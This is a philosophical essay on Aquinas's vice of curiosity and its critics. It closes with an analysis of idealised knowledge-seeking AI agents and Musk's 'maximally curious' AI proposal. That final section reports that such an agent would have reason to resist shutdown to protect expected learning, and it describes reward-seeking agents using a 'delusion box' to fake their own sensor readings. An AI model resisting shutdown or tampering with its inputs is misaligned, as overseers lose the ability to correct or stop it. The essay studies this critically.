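Much of the second article comes from one chapter of Augustine's autobiography, *The Confessions of St. Augustin*. Augustine takes the phrase "the lust of the eyes" ("concupiscence of the eyes" in the translation of Aquinas) from the First Letter of John and applies it to the appetite for knowledge through all the senses. He defends this by noting that people use "see" for the other senses, as in "see how it sounds" and "see how it tastes", but nobody says "listen how it glows".

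Augustine then distinguishes this appetite from the love of pleasure. Pleasure-seekers go after what is beautiful, melodious or soft, while curious people also go after the opposite, just to try it. For example, people flock to a mangled corpse, shudder and turn pale, although they would be afraid to see it in a dream. He blames the same "malady" for the strange sights in the theatre, for magic, and for demands that God work miracles just to test him. He also blames it for research into the hidden powers of nature, which he thinks is unprofitable and pursued by people who "desire nothing but to know".

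Augustine finds this curiosity in himself too. He is glad that he no longer cares about the courses of the stars, but at home he often watches a lizard catching flies or a spider tangling them in her web. He goes on to praise the Creator, but he admits that this isn't why he started watching.

Aquinas keeps Augustine's "lust of the eyes", his contrast between curiosity and pleasure, and his example of the dog chasing the hare. He drops Augustine's general complaint about research into nature, and says instead that it is virtuous to attend to sensible things in an orderly way "for the sake of the study of intelligible truth". Kołos (2014), in *Imagining Otherness*, illustrates the difference with Augustine's example of the corpse. On Aquinas's view, the pleasure of understanding can replace the pleasure of sight even when the sight is unpleasant. Augustine was describing a crowd drawn to something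 strange, not people pursuing knowledge. If an anatomy student and a passer-by looked at the same body for the same length of time, Aquinas could still praise the student.

Still, Aquinas has not reversed Augustine. Aquinas says that knowledge of creatures needs an end beyond itself, and Augustine gives it one when he turns from the spider to its Creator. Aquinas is more willing than Augustine to believe that scholars can do the same in the ordinary course of their work.

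Aquinas also mentions Augustine's friend Alypius, whose story Augustine tells earlier in the *Confessions*. Alypius went to Rome to study law and detested the gladiatorial games. Some fellow students dragged him to the amphitheatre. He told them they could put his body there but could not make him watch, and he shut his eyes. When a fighter fell, the crowd roared, and Alypius, overcome by curiosity, looked. He had expected to despise whatever he saw, but he drank in the savagery and shouted with the rest. Later he came back and brought others with him.

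In the *Summa*, the objector uses Alypius to argue that watching games belongs to curiosity, then denies that it is sinful, because people naturally enjoy representations, as Aristotle had said of poetry. This defence fits gladiator fights poorly, since the fighters really were wounded and killed. Aquinas replies that watching becomes sinful when it makes a person prone to lust or cruelty. His reply describes Alypius well and adds to the list of ways the desire to know goes wrong. Alypius's looking was bad because it made him prone to cruelty, even though he did not look for that purpose and the fight did not interrupt any useful thought.

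### Bernard on wanting to know only in order to know

Bernard of Clairvaux, an abbot of the century before Aquinas, was harder on curiosity. In *Sermons on the Song of Songs*, he sorts people by why they want knowledge. Some want to know only in order to know, which he calls "shameful curiosity". Some want to be known, which is vanity, and some want to sell their learning for money or honours, which is profiteering. Those who want to serve others have charity, and those who want to benefit themselves have prudence.

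Bernard means a moral and spiritual benefit. In the translation in the Holy See's *Doctor Mellifluus* (1953), a papal letter about him, the last group seek knowledge "in order to be edified". He also says there that the order in which people learn things matters, as do their zeal and purpose, and that they should begin with whatever most helps them towards salvation.

Aquinas's list includes vanity as a harmful aim, but it has no separate category for profiteering and doesn't repeat Bernard's condemnation of those who want to know only in order to know. Aquinas could hardly have accepted that condemnation without qualification, because he says that knowledge of truth is good in itself. The closest fault on his list is seeking knowledge without directing it to its proper end, and this applies only to knowledge of creatures. He finds no fault in wanting to know God simply in order to know God,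 because he thinks human happiness consists in that knowledge. He also seems to allow enjoying a truth about beetles for its own sake, as long as the desire to know doesn't stop there.

In his other treatment of the subject, *Degrees of Humility*, Bernard writes about monks and makes curiosity the first of twelve degrees of pride. He describes a monk whom everyone thought sensible, but who starts staring about him, thrusting his head forward and pricking up his ears. The monk has grown too sluggish to examine himself, so he becomes inquisitive about others. Bernard allows two good reasons for looking up, to seek help and to give it. He then imagines Eve protesting that God forbade her to eat the fruit, not to look at it. Bernard concedes that looking may not be an offence in itself, but says that it invites one, and tells her that "to know evil is not knowledge but folly".

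Aquinas lists all twelve of these degrees of pride in CCEL's *Whether the four species of pride are fittingly assigned by Gregory?*, where he explains curiosity, in Bernard's sense, as looking around in every direction in a disordered way. He doesn't mention Bernard in his question on the vice of curiosity, where he treats pride as something a student may aim at rather than a result of staring. The two accounts are compatible, since pride can both cause curiosity and grow from it, as the essay in Mere Orthodoxy observes.

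Aquinas allows watching a neighbour for one's own good or for the neighbour's, and these reasons resemble Bernard's two reasons for looking up. But Aquinas could not accept what Bernard says to Eve. If knowledge of any truth is good in itself, so is knowledge of evil, and both a judge and a priest hearing confessions need it to do their work.

### How well the list holds together

Aquinas names no forbidden subjects in his account of bad curiosity. Harmful aim, missing end and prying are faults of purpose. A forbidden source concerns where the knowledge comes from, overreach concerns how well the subject suits the person studying it, and neglected duty depends on what else that person ought to be doing. The missing end applies only to knowledge of creatures, but Aquinas's remedy is to direct that knowledge to its due end, not to avoid the subject. A woman might therefore be right to read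 a page at three o'clock and wrong to read it at four, if by then she ought to be doing something else.

The faults overlap. Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz describe professors who take credit for supervising theses but leave the students to manage alone. If such a professor is busy with a project that he can't handle and took on for fame, he neglects his duty, overreaches and pursues a harmful aim all at once. The overlap is not a serious defect in the list, since one act can be wrong in several ways.

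Some of the faults can occur even when a person refers his knowledge to God. This matters because of a more serious worry, that failing to refer knowledge to God might include all the other faults. It does include some, since anyone who studies in order to sin, for example, is not referring his knowledge to God. But a devout widow who consults a medium to learn about heaven is at fault for her source, not her purpose, and a pious beginner who misreads a difficult book about the Trinity may be guilty only of studying something beyond his ability.

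The list also has gaps. It covers harm that the inquirer intends better than harm he ought to foresee. Suppose a chemist works out a simple way to make a nerve gas, purely because the problem interests him, and publishes it. He doesn't want anyone to use it, so he has no harmful aim, and he may have neglected no other duty. Aquinas could call the publication imprudent and unjust, but most people would also say that the chemist should have thought about the danger before he began. Aquinas comes closest to this in his reply about the games, where he condemns watching them because of the effects, but those effects are on the spectator's own character.

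Aquinas's list of the faults of curiosity also omits cruel methods. A scientist may hurt people to obtain knowledge that she means to use well, without learning from any forbidden teacher. Aquinas would no doubt still condemn her for injustice.

Violations of privacy are harder to place on Aquinas's list. Suppose a nurse on her break opens the medical record of a man she knew at school, to find out how he is. She wishes him well and tells nobody, and he never learns of it. She is not prying in Aquinas's sense, because she doesn't mean to despise, disparage or disturb him. Nor is she studying something beyond her understanding or neglecting a patient. Most people would still say that she did wrong. Her act fits best under learning from a forbidden source, if that category includes records she has no permission to open. Aquinas also says that those who watch a neighbour in order to correct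 him should act according to the duty of their position. If that condition extends to other kind motives, it would explain why she could have read the record if the man had been her patient.

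## Whether curiosity is a vice at all, and whether the account needs God

Few people would now call curiosity a vice, though most would blame the nurse who opened an old schoolmate's medical record. The word's reputation changed in early modern Europe, when philosophers defended the study of nature against theologians who distrusted it. If that distrust was only an obstacle to science, there may be little point in reviving Aquinas's list.

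### The charge that the doctrine held back science

The most ambitious history of this change is *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, by the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg (1983). It follows what he calls the "trial" of theoretical curiosity, the human interest in knowing about the world, from ancient Greece to Freud. Paganini (2018), in *Hobbes Philosopher of Curiosity*, sums up the argument. From Augustine onwards, Christianity set curiosity about the outer world against the search for God, and treated it as a vain desire or even a sin of pride. Early modern thinkers, especially Francis Bacon, restored its good name and tied it to useful knowledge and control over nature. By the time of Descartes the matter seemed settled, because a method for reaching the truth had replaced the spontaneous wish to know.

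A blogger's notes on one chapter, *Hans Blumenberg, The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (2008), quote Blumenberg's explanation of why the change came when it did. In his account, God seemed hidden and arbitrary by the end of the Middle Ages, and people lost hope of knowing him. Nature then gave them a subject they could never finish studying, and its infinity took the place of God's.

In *The advancement of learning*, the English statesman and philosopher Bacon answers certain "divines" who, he reports, blamed the fall of man on the desire for too much knowledge. They quoted St Paul's remark that knowledge puffs people up and his warning against vain philosophy. Bacon replies that Adam already knew nature when he named the animals, and came to no harm by it. Adam fell because he proudly wanted to decide for himself what was good and evil. Bacon adds that no quantity of knowledge can make the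 mind swell, since only God can fill it. The danger is in the quality of the knowledge, which turns poisonous without charity, its "corrective spice". He concludes that nobody should think a person can "search too far" in either theology or the study of nature.

In his question on the vice of curiosity (available in full at New Advent), Aquinas quotes the same two passages from Paul, but only to warn against pride in knowledge and against philosophers who attack the faith. He approves of philosophy itself and doesn't infer from either passage that people should know less, so Bacon could have quoted him against the divines.

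Bacon is also less friendly to curiosity than his reputation suggests. In a passage from the same 1605 book, reprinted in The Marginalian (2013), he says that the greatest error in learning is to misplace its "last or furthest end". The first wrong motive he mentions is "a natural curiosity and inquisitive appetite". Others, as Liberty Fund (2023) explains, are the wish to win arguments and, most often, the wish for money and a profession. Bacon thinks people should seek knowledge "for the glory of the Creator and the relief of man's estate", meaning the improvement of human life. He therefore also objects to inquiry that lacks the right end, and in one respect he is harsher than Aquinas, who seems to let people enjoy a truth about beetles for its own sake on the way to that end.

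Aquinas and Bacon disagree about where the study of nature leads. Aquinas wants people to refer their knowledge of creatures to the knowledge of God. Bacon says that studying creatures yields no perfect knowledge of God, only wonder, which he calls "broken knowledge", and he warns against mixing theology with natural science. He still thinks science is good for religion in the long run, because someone who stops at natural causes may forget the highest cause, but will return to it by going on to see how the causes depend on each other. According to the blogger's notes, Blumenberg similarly reads Aquinas as saying that the curious person's mistake is to stop an inquiry before it is finished.

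Thomas Hobbes broke with Aquinas more sharply. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651), he defines curiosity as the "desire to know why, and how" and calls it "a lust of the mind". He means this mostly as praise, though it sounds like Augustine's "lust of the eyes". He says that curiosity distinguishes people from animals, as reason does, and that its delight outlasts any bodily pleasure. Paganini explains that, for Hobbes, animals also look for the means to what they want, as a hunting dog does, but only people ask what they could do with an object if they had it. This kind of curiosity serves power, which Hobbes defines as any present means to a future good.

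In a later chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes denies that there is any *finis ultimus*, or final aim, in which the mind could rest. He says happiness in this life is continually getting what one wants, and he calls the theologians' phrase for the sight of God in heaven unintelligible. Aquinas had also noticed that the desire to know never stops in this life, but he inferred that something beyond this life must satisfy it. If Hobbes is right, knowledge has no final end, so nobody can refer it to one. His argument doesn't affect the other faults of curiosity. For example, a judge who amuses himself with geometry while his cases wait is neglecting them whether or not life has a final aim.

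Blumenberg's evidence for the historical charge consists mainly of what philosophers and theologians wrote. It can show that defenders of science felt they had to answer the old suspicion of curiosity. To show how much science the suspicion prevented, a historian would have to find people who dropped or hid their research because of it. *Blumenberg's Problematic Secularization Thesis* (2021) also challenges his claim that Augustine rejected theoretical curiosity, and Paganini complains that he left out Montaigne and Hobbes's theory of curiosity. Aquinas's account could still discourage research, however. A bishop who took seriously its requirement that study be directed to knowing God could ask any astronomer what her tables had to do with God, and she might find it safer to study something else.

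### Philosophers who count curiosity as a virtue

Present-day virtue epistemologists, who study intellectual character, usually list curiosity among the virtues. Ross (2018), in *The Virtue of Curiosity*, notes that few of them argue for this and tries to do so. A person can be curious often but about the wrong things or at the wrong time, so Ross proposes that virtuous curiosity has to be discerning, exacting and timely. A discerning person cares more about a fundamental question of science than about football transfers. An exacting person isn't content to hear that the Weimar Republic had hyperinflation because of "imprudent economic policies", but doesn't spend years on a perpetual motion machine either. An academic whose interest in new ideas keeps her from ever finishing a project fails to be timely.

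Ross adds that curiosity is a virtue only if the person values knowledge for more than the benefits it brings. Ross's example is a scientist named Clement, who is curious about all the right questions, but only because he wants to beat his rivals and gain influence. When an opponent solves a puzzle, Clement feels bitter regret and takes no pleasure in the answer, so Ross says his curiosity isn't a virtue.

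In much of their dispute, Ross and Aquinas use the word "curiosity" for different things. Aquinas would also find fault with Clement, who studies for the sake of pride. He would object to the academic who never finishes, if she owes someone the work, and he could call the perpetual motion machine overreach. And Ross doesn't defend gossip or idle distraction. Stewart-Rozema observes that people often use "curiosity" for both the virtuous mean and the extremes on either side of it. We have separate words for responses to danger, so a person can praise courage and condemn rashness without seeming to contradict herself.

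Critics of curiosity who don't argue from Christianity confirm that the disagreement is partly verbal. In *Curiouser and Curiouser*, McMullin (2025) finds complaints about curiosity in the ancient writers Plutarch and Seneca, and at greater length in the twentieth-century philosopher Martin Heidegger. For Heidegger, curious people want "only to see". They move on to the next thing as soon as they have seen the last, and what they look at means nothing to them. They use novelty to avoid the question of what to do with their lives. Ross would not call such people virtuous either, since they never stay with a question long enough to understand the answer.

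Ross and Aquinas still have some real disagreements. Ross thinks that a geologist who wants to understand rocks only to get a job with an oil company lacks the virtue of curiosity. Aquinas doesn't object to studying for a living, and he counts a carpenter's attention to wood as study. Ross also says that slogging through logic exercises out of a sense that they are good for the mind is admirable but isn't curiosity, whereas for Aquinas that effort belongs to studiousness. Ross praises Ptolemy's curiosity about the cosmos even though Ptolemy got it wrong, while Aquinas warns against studies in which people easily fall into error.

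The largest difference concerns wrongs done to other people. Suppose a historian secretly copies a dead poet's letters from his widow's desk. Her questions are important, she pursues them thoroughly and at a suitable time, and she isn't after fame. Ross could condemn the copying as unjust and still admire her curiosity. He leaves open whether curiosity that damages a person's relationships is an intellectual fault or only a moral one. Aquinas judges the desire and the way she satisfies it together, at least if the sources he forbids include other people's private papers. On Ross's account, parents could succeed completely in teaching a child curiosity and still have to teach the child separately not to read other people's letters.

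### Knowledge as a basic good

Another objection comes from philosophers who admire Aquinas. Germain Grisez and John Finnis, who developed a modern theory of natural law, hold that knowledge is a *basic good*, meaning that, like life and friendship, it gives people a reason to act without having to serve any further end. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Finnis uses "curiosity" for the desire to find something out just for the sake of knowing it. He argues that a sceptic who denies the value of knowledge refutes himself, since he offers the denial as something worth knowing. Finnis also lists religion as a basic good, but he doesn't treat the others as mere means to it. If he is right, an entomologist who wants only to understand beetles needs no further justification.

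Aquinas can accept a good deal of this. He agrees that knowledge is good in itself, but says that people must regulate their desire even for good things. Finnis agrees, since he doesn't hold that every truth is equally worth knowing or that people should pursue knowledge at every moment. Friendship is a basic good, but a man can still do wrong by lying in court for a friend. In the same way, people can commit most of the faults on Aquinas's list in seeking knowledge, even if knowledge is a basic good.

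The objection to the missing end is harder to defend. Aquinas might say that people can want a thing both for itself and for something further. A couple walking along the cliffs to the pub can still enjoy the walk for its own sake. Similarly, the entomologist could enjoy understanding beetles and also refer what she learns to God. But this shows only that she may do so, and Aquinas says that she goes wrong if she doesn't. To show that, he needs his further claim that perfect happiness consists in knowing the highest truth. Someone who accepts basic goods but not this claim has no reason to call her study disordered.

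### Owning knowledge and receiving it as a gift

The theologian Paul Griffiths, on whom Ruddell relies, instead finds the fault in wanting to own what one knows. According to Douglas Henry's admiring review in Christian Scholar's Review, Griffiths's book *Intellectual Appetite* (2009) contrasts curious people, who want this ownership, with studious people, who receive knowledge as a gift. A Scriptorium Daily piece, also titled *Intellectual Appetite*, quotes another reviewer, John Cavadini, who says that for Griffiths every desire to know is a desire for closeness to something. Curious people turn this closeness into ownership, so they enjoy themselves as owners rather than the thing they know.

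Griffiths calls the habit "enclosure by sequestration". As First Things' *Brain Food* describes it, a person cuts one piece of truth off from the rest because a separate piece is easier to control. Knowledge of a mutation in frogs could lead to the genetics of other animals, and eventually to the question of why anything exists, but the curious person keeps it separate. His account leads Griffiths to attack the thinking behind copyright, since a truth doesn't shrink when people share it, and to say that progress and novelty are "of no particular interest to the studious".

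Griffiths's account answers the basic-good objection better than Aquinas's does, because it allows people to love knowledge for itself and blames them for loving their possession of it. It also fits Clement, who should be glad to have the answer to the puzzle but is miserable because the answer isn't his. A reader can see what is wrong with that without any theology. The idea that knowledge is a gift does need theology, because a gift needs a giver. *Epistemology of ingratitude* (Theopolis Institute, 2006) quotes Blumenberg's remark that modern knowledge "justifies itself" and owes God no thanks. Griffiths could accept that as a description of the modern age and regard it as an admission of ingratitude.

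The reviewer in First Things admires Griffiths's book but thinks it overemphasizes ownership. Augustine described Alypius as wounded, riveted and drunk after he opened his eyes at the gladiator fight. The spectacle owned Alypius, the reviewer writes, and scholars gripped by a pet theory are in much the same state. Other people only want gossip to distract them. The reviewer also finds Griffiths unfair to science, since Newton's mathematics connected the orbits of the planets with the flight of an arrow, which is the opposite of isolating a truth. Cavadini worries that a book meant to follow Augustine has an "un-Augustinian feel".

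These criticisms are fair, and the account is also too narrow to replace Aquinas's list. The nurse doesn't want to own her schoolmate's medical history. A man who shares everything he learns can still neglect his children to learn it. A medical researcher should care about progress, because her patients do.

### What could take the place of God

In Aquinas's theory, God is the end that finally satisfies the desire to know. Referring to this end also lets Aquinas criticise an inquirer who has committed no other fault. A reader can keep God as the end, substitute another, or do without one.

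**Keeping the theology** preserves both jobs, and it is the only choice that leaves Aquinas's theory intact. But the theory can then persuade only people who share many of his beliefs. Belief in God isn't enough, since Bacon believed in God and still denied that studying nature leads to perfect knowledge of him. Keeping the theology also implies that every atheist scientist's work contains a disorder, even if the scientist's life is otherwise admirable. And the theory would be hard to apply to a machine that can't refer what it learns to God, even if machines can have virtues in some sense.

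Bacon offers a model for **putting the good of persons in God's place**, since he wanted people to refer knowledge to "the good of men and mankind". Stewart-Rozema makes a similar proposal. She argues that curiosity and care for others support each other, and that virtuous curiosity must at least not conflict with care. If the good of persons is the end, the nerve-gas chemist would be at fault because he hadn't referred his work to anyone's good, even though he had no harmful aim.

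But a cosmologist who studies the first second of the universe may not have done so either. If the rule condemns her, it condemns some of the best inquiry. Its defender could answer that her own understanding is part of the good of persons, but then so is the chemist's, and the rule no longer condemns anyone. The rule also gives the desire to know nowhere to rest, since there will always be more people to help.

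The common good is a different end from the good of each person. Suppose a health ministry could find the cause of a rare disease by reading a million private records without asking the patients. Reading them might serve the common good, if that means the greatest total benefit, but not the good of each person, if that includes having a say over one's own secrets. Someone also has to decide what the common good is. Hobbes held that nothing is absolutely good or evil, and that in a state the common rule of good and evil comes from whoever represents the state. Few scientists would want a government to have the final say on which questions are worth asking.

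**Dropping the missing end** from the list of faults and keeping the others requires the least belief. An atheist, a follower of Finnis and probably Ross could all agree that people shouldn't study in order to do harm, neglect what they owe others, or pry. But these rules place no limit on a rich man with no dependants who spends forty years memorising old railway timetables that he bought honestly and is well able to learn. Aquinas could say that this desire has no proper end. Someone who has dropped that fault can still say, with Ross, that timetables are trivial, but couldn't say that of chemistry if the man had spent the forty years on that instead.

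Another problem is that if duties and harms fully explain when curiosity is wrong, justice and prudence might cover the whole subject and leave studiousness no separate role. Ross mentions a similar possibility about curiosity, that other virtues could explain why people praise it, and doesn't rule it out. A defender of studiousness can reply that a person still has to want the right knowledge at the right time. A judge may know that his cases come first and still find it hard to stop studying geometry.

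For readers who don't share Aquinas's theology, the best choice is probably to drop the missing end and add a weaker demand about persons. Inquirers wouldn't have to aim at anyone's good, but they would have to consider how their inquiry could affect other people and be willing to stop or change course because of it. The cosmologist meets this demand without having to justify her subject. The chemist doesn't meet it, and it is stricter than the rule against harmful aims because it also covers harm he should have foreseen. But the demand only limits inquiry and doesn't give it an end, so the cosmologist can't use it to decide when she knows enough.

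## Agents whose only goal is knowledge: the mathematics and the claim that they would be safe

The cosmologist also wants friends, money and sleep, so something usually interrupts her research even if no rule tells her when she knows enough. Theorists of reinforcement learning have defined an agent whose only goal is to gain information. Nobody has built it, and nobody could build its ideal form, but its goal is a formula, so people can work out what it would do. This is relevant to a proposal by Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Since 2023 he has argued that a very curious AI would look after humanity because it would find humanity interesting.

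### Measuring what an observation teaches

The agent starts with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. When it observes something, it raises the probability of the worlds that made the observation likely and lowers the rest. Information gain measures the size of this revision. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, define it as the divergence of the belief after the observation from the belief before it:

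information gain = Σ w′(ν) × log₂ [ w′(ν) / w(ν) ]

Here ν is a possible world, w(ν) is its probability before the observation, w′(ν) is its probability afterwards, and Σ is the sum over all the worlds. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is zero if no probability has changed, and positive otherwise.

Suppose the robot looking for its charger thinks the left cupboard is seven times as likely to hold it as the right one. If it opens the left cupboard and finds the charger, the probability of "left" rises from 7/8 to 1, and the robot gains log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. If the cupboard is empty, the probability of "right" rises from 1/8 to 1, and the robot gains 3 bits. Before looking, it expects to gain 7/8 × 0.19 + 1/8 × 3, or about 0.54 bits. If it had started with even odds, either result would have given it exactly 1 bit.

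Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, instead defines information gain as the fall in the *entropy* of the agent's beliefs. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 bits for something certain and 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The two definitions always give the same expected gain, but they can disagree about a particular observation. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that a bridge is safe, and a report leaves her only 50 per cent sure. Her entropy has risen by 0.53 bits, so her gain is -0.53 bits by Leike's definition, but 0.74 bits by the first. The first definition is closer to what people mean by learning, which includes finding out that you were overconfident.

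The agent plans up to some horizon, say a thousand steps ahead. The value of a policy is the total gain it expects over that time:

V(policy) = Σ P(h) × information gain from h

Each h is a sequence of observations that might follow if the agent adopts the policy, and P(h) is the probability the agent gives to that sequence. The agent adopts the policy with the highest V. Cohen and colleagues prove that V also equals the agent's expected prediction error, meaning how far the forecasts under its different hypotheses about the world differ from its average forecast. In effect, the agent chooses the policy whose results its hypotheses disagree about most.

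The formula contains nothing else, so a designer who also wanted the agent to be useful, or to avoid breaking things, would have to add a term for that.

### A fixed lever and a fair coin

A world with three levers illustrates the difference between information and unpredictability. Each lever flashes red or green when the agent pulls it. The first always flashes the same colour, but the agent doesn't know which and thinks both equally likely. The second works like a fair coin, and the agent knows this. The third flashes one colour three-quarters of the time, but the agent doesn't know which.

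| Lever | Entropy of first flash | Gain from first pull | Entropy of second flash | Gain from second pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, colour unknown | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Known fair coin | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Biased, direction unknown | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 0.95 bits | 0.14 bits |

The agent learns everything about the fixed lever from one pull. The coin stays unpredictable, but the agent learns nothing from it, because no flash changes what the agent believes about how the lever works. The agent learns a little from each pull of the biased lever. However often it pulls, the total it can expect to learn never exceeds 1 bit, because there was only one yes-or-no question to answer.

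An *entropy-seeking* agent chooses actions that make its observations as unpredictable as possible. Ten pulls of the coin give it 10 bits of entropy. If it puts even odds on the fixed lever's colour, pulling that lever once and the coin nine times gives the same total, so it has no reason to prefer either plan. But if it is already 90 per cent sure that the fixed lever flashes red, a first pull gives only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit from the coin. The agent therefore stays with the coin and never finds out whether the fixed lever flashes red. An *information-seeking* agent with the same beliefs tries the fixed lever, because it expects to learn 0.47 bits from it and nothing from the coin.

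The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a test of this kind, in which agents are placed in a simulated grid with a tile next to the starting square that produces random signals. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and kept watching the tile, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored the grid. Since the designer placed the tile there to trap them, the test shows only that such agents can get stuck, not how often they would. Trained agents rewarded for surprise can have the same weakness.

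### What the theorems establish

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) wanted an agent that needs no teacher. An ordinary reinforcement learner depends on someone to set its task through rewards, whereas Orseau's agent tries only to explore its whole world as well as possible. Orseau proved that, for certain ways of setting the horizon, the value of the agent's behavior approaches that of the best possible policy.

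That agent sought entropy. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the result for deterministic worlds, where nothing happens by chance. In such a world every surprise rules out at least one false hypothesis, so seeking entropy is the same as seeking information. The two differ only when the world contains something random, like the coin lever.

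In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) therefore replaced entropy with information gain. They show that the new agent doesn't count noise as information, learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

An agent that wants only information can learn to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take. Suppose a diner wrongly believes that the Thai restaurant on the corner is bad. If she wants only good dinners, she may never go in and so never discover her mistake. Leike and Hutter point out that ordinary reward-seeking learners have this problem, because they generally learn the value only of what they do. If the diner wanted only information, she would go to the Thai restaurant as long as she had any real doubt about it. In the long run, she would leave untried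 only the actions whose results she could already predict.

The agent's reason for avoiding traps also comes from the formula. Suppose the agent stands between a corridor and a room whose door locks for good behind anyone who enters. Seeing the room would give the agent 3 bits, and exploring the corridor would give it 20. Entering the room first would yield only 3 bits, while exploring the corridor first would yield 23, because the agent could still enter the room afterwards. So it explores the corridor first. Once there is nothing left to learn outside the room, the formula gives the agent a reason to go in, because it would gain 3 bits and being locked in would no longer keep it from learning anything else.

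Being switched off is also a trap for such an agent. If it expects to learn 20 bits tomorrow and someone turns it off tonight, it loses those bits, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown if it can. It doesn't value its existence in itself, and would give it up to learn the last 3 bits in the world. But a technician trying to turn it off on an ordinary day might not notice any difference between its resistance and a wish to live.

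Ring and Orseau examine this resemblance more closely in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by imagining a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite what its own sensors report. An agent that wants reward will use the box to show itself the highest reward forever. They calculate that if the maximum reward is 1 per step and the agent expects 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box works, if not sooner. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly will use the box to show itself something monotonous, and so blind itself to the world. An agent that wants knowledge has little use for the box, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it made up.

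Ring and Orseau then suppose that the world can alter or delete the agent's program. Under some conditions, the reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeker also tries to survive, and becomes "somewhat more timorous", but survival can't be its only aim, because an agent can remain intact for years without learning anything. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do a very wide range of tasks. Their arguments are mostly informal. They also judge an agent by whether it behaves as its designers intended, and an agent could do that while causing a great deal of harm to everyone around it.

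*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a bleaker result about a related kind of agent, which seeks reward but explores so thoroughly that its performance is sure to approach the best possible in any computable world. Under an assumption about the world it is actually in, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

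This doesn't contradict the theorem about traps. Orseau and colleagues' agent acts on its beliefs, so it avoids a room that it expects to be locked in. An agent that must succeed in every computable world can't rely on its beliefs to that extent, and has to keep testing actions that look bad. "Optimal" is also weaker than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues' definition compares the agent with the best that anyone could do from the agent's present position, so an agent already in a trap can still be optimal if it does as well as possible from there.

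All these results describe idealised agents. The theorems assume that the agent's list of possible worlds includes the true one, and the list usually contains every world a computer could simulate. Leike and Hutter prove that a program could approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker by giving a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody watching would know when it had settled. A real machine would have to use a much shorter list and much cruder planning, and nobody has proved that it would still ignore noise or stay out of traps.

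### Whether it would ever finish

The expected fall in the agent's entropy can't be greater than the entropy it started with, because entropy is never negative. If the agent begins with 1,024 equally likely worlds, its entropy is 10 bits, so its total expected gain can't exceed 10 bits, even if it runs forever. The limit can still be finite when the list of worlds is infinite. If the first world has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the entropy is 2 bits.

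Theorists usually prefer a *universal prior*, which gives some probability to every computable world and favours simple ones. If the shortest program that simulates a world is K bits long, the world gets a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ. Each long program has a tiny probability, but there are so many of them that the prior's entropy is infinite. The agent's expected gain over an endless future may then be infinite too. Leike notes that a theorist can keep it finite by discounting later gains, so that a bit next year counts for less than a bit today, or by choosing a prior with finite entropy.

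Cohen and colleagues do the latter by multiplying K in the exponent by a number slightly greater than 1, which makes complicated worlds a little less likely. They chose this change because it makes the analysis easier. They prove that the agent's expected gain then falls to zero, because there was only a finite amount to learn. Their own agent mostly pursues reward but sometimes goes on an "expedition" to learn something, and it does this less often as there is less left to learn. Whether an ideal knowledge-seeker would ever stop being curious can thus depend on a technical choice in its starting beliefs.

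Even under the universal prior, no particular computable world is infinitely informative. If the shortest program for the true world is a million bits long, an agent that becomes certain of it has moved about a million bits from its starting beliefs. But the agent can't know this limit in advance, so as far as it can tell, it may always be in a world that takes much longer to learn.

The agent with a finite prior fits Aquinas's view that the desire to understand would end only in someone who understood everything. It never decides that it has enough information, and it stops only when there is none left to gain.

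The agent is less like Aquinas's inquirer in what it wants to know. The inquirer wants to understand kinds of things, but the agent's beliefs are about whole worlds, including every particular in them. Suppose the agent thinks a new vaccine is as likely to work as not. Finding out whether it works is worth 1 bit, while learning a stranger's seven-digit telephone number is worth about 23 bits if every digit is equally likely. The agent might also learn something about immune systems in general from the vaccine trial, which would make the trial worth more, but it would still have a strong reason to learn telephone numbers.

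### The proposal for a "maximally curious" AI

When Musk announced xAI in 2023, he proposed making its AI "maximally curious". Scott Alexander's essay *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes his reasons. Musk argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He also preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, since a programmer would first have to decide whose morality to use.

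He gave a longer version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI has to exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it will want intelligence to spread. It will also be curious about where humanity is going. It would gain very little by getting rid of people, perhaps the material for a few more robots identical to the ones it already had, and it would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. He added that "these things are only probabilities" and that people won't be in control of anything vastly more intelligent than they are.

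In October 2026 Musk made much the same case to his biographer, Walter Isaacson. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the interview, he wants developers to give AI a love of truth and a curiosity about everything, so that it will value human civilisation as an evolving specimen. He expects a superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them.

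Patel had raised the chimpanzees as an objection in February, pointing out that people try to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. When asked whether a reserve was the best that humans could hope for, he said that he would tell Grok to expand human consciousness. This is a sensible addition, but it is a separate goal, and nobody would need to give it to an AI if curiosity were enough to make the AI want it.

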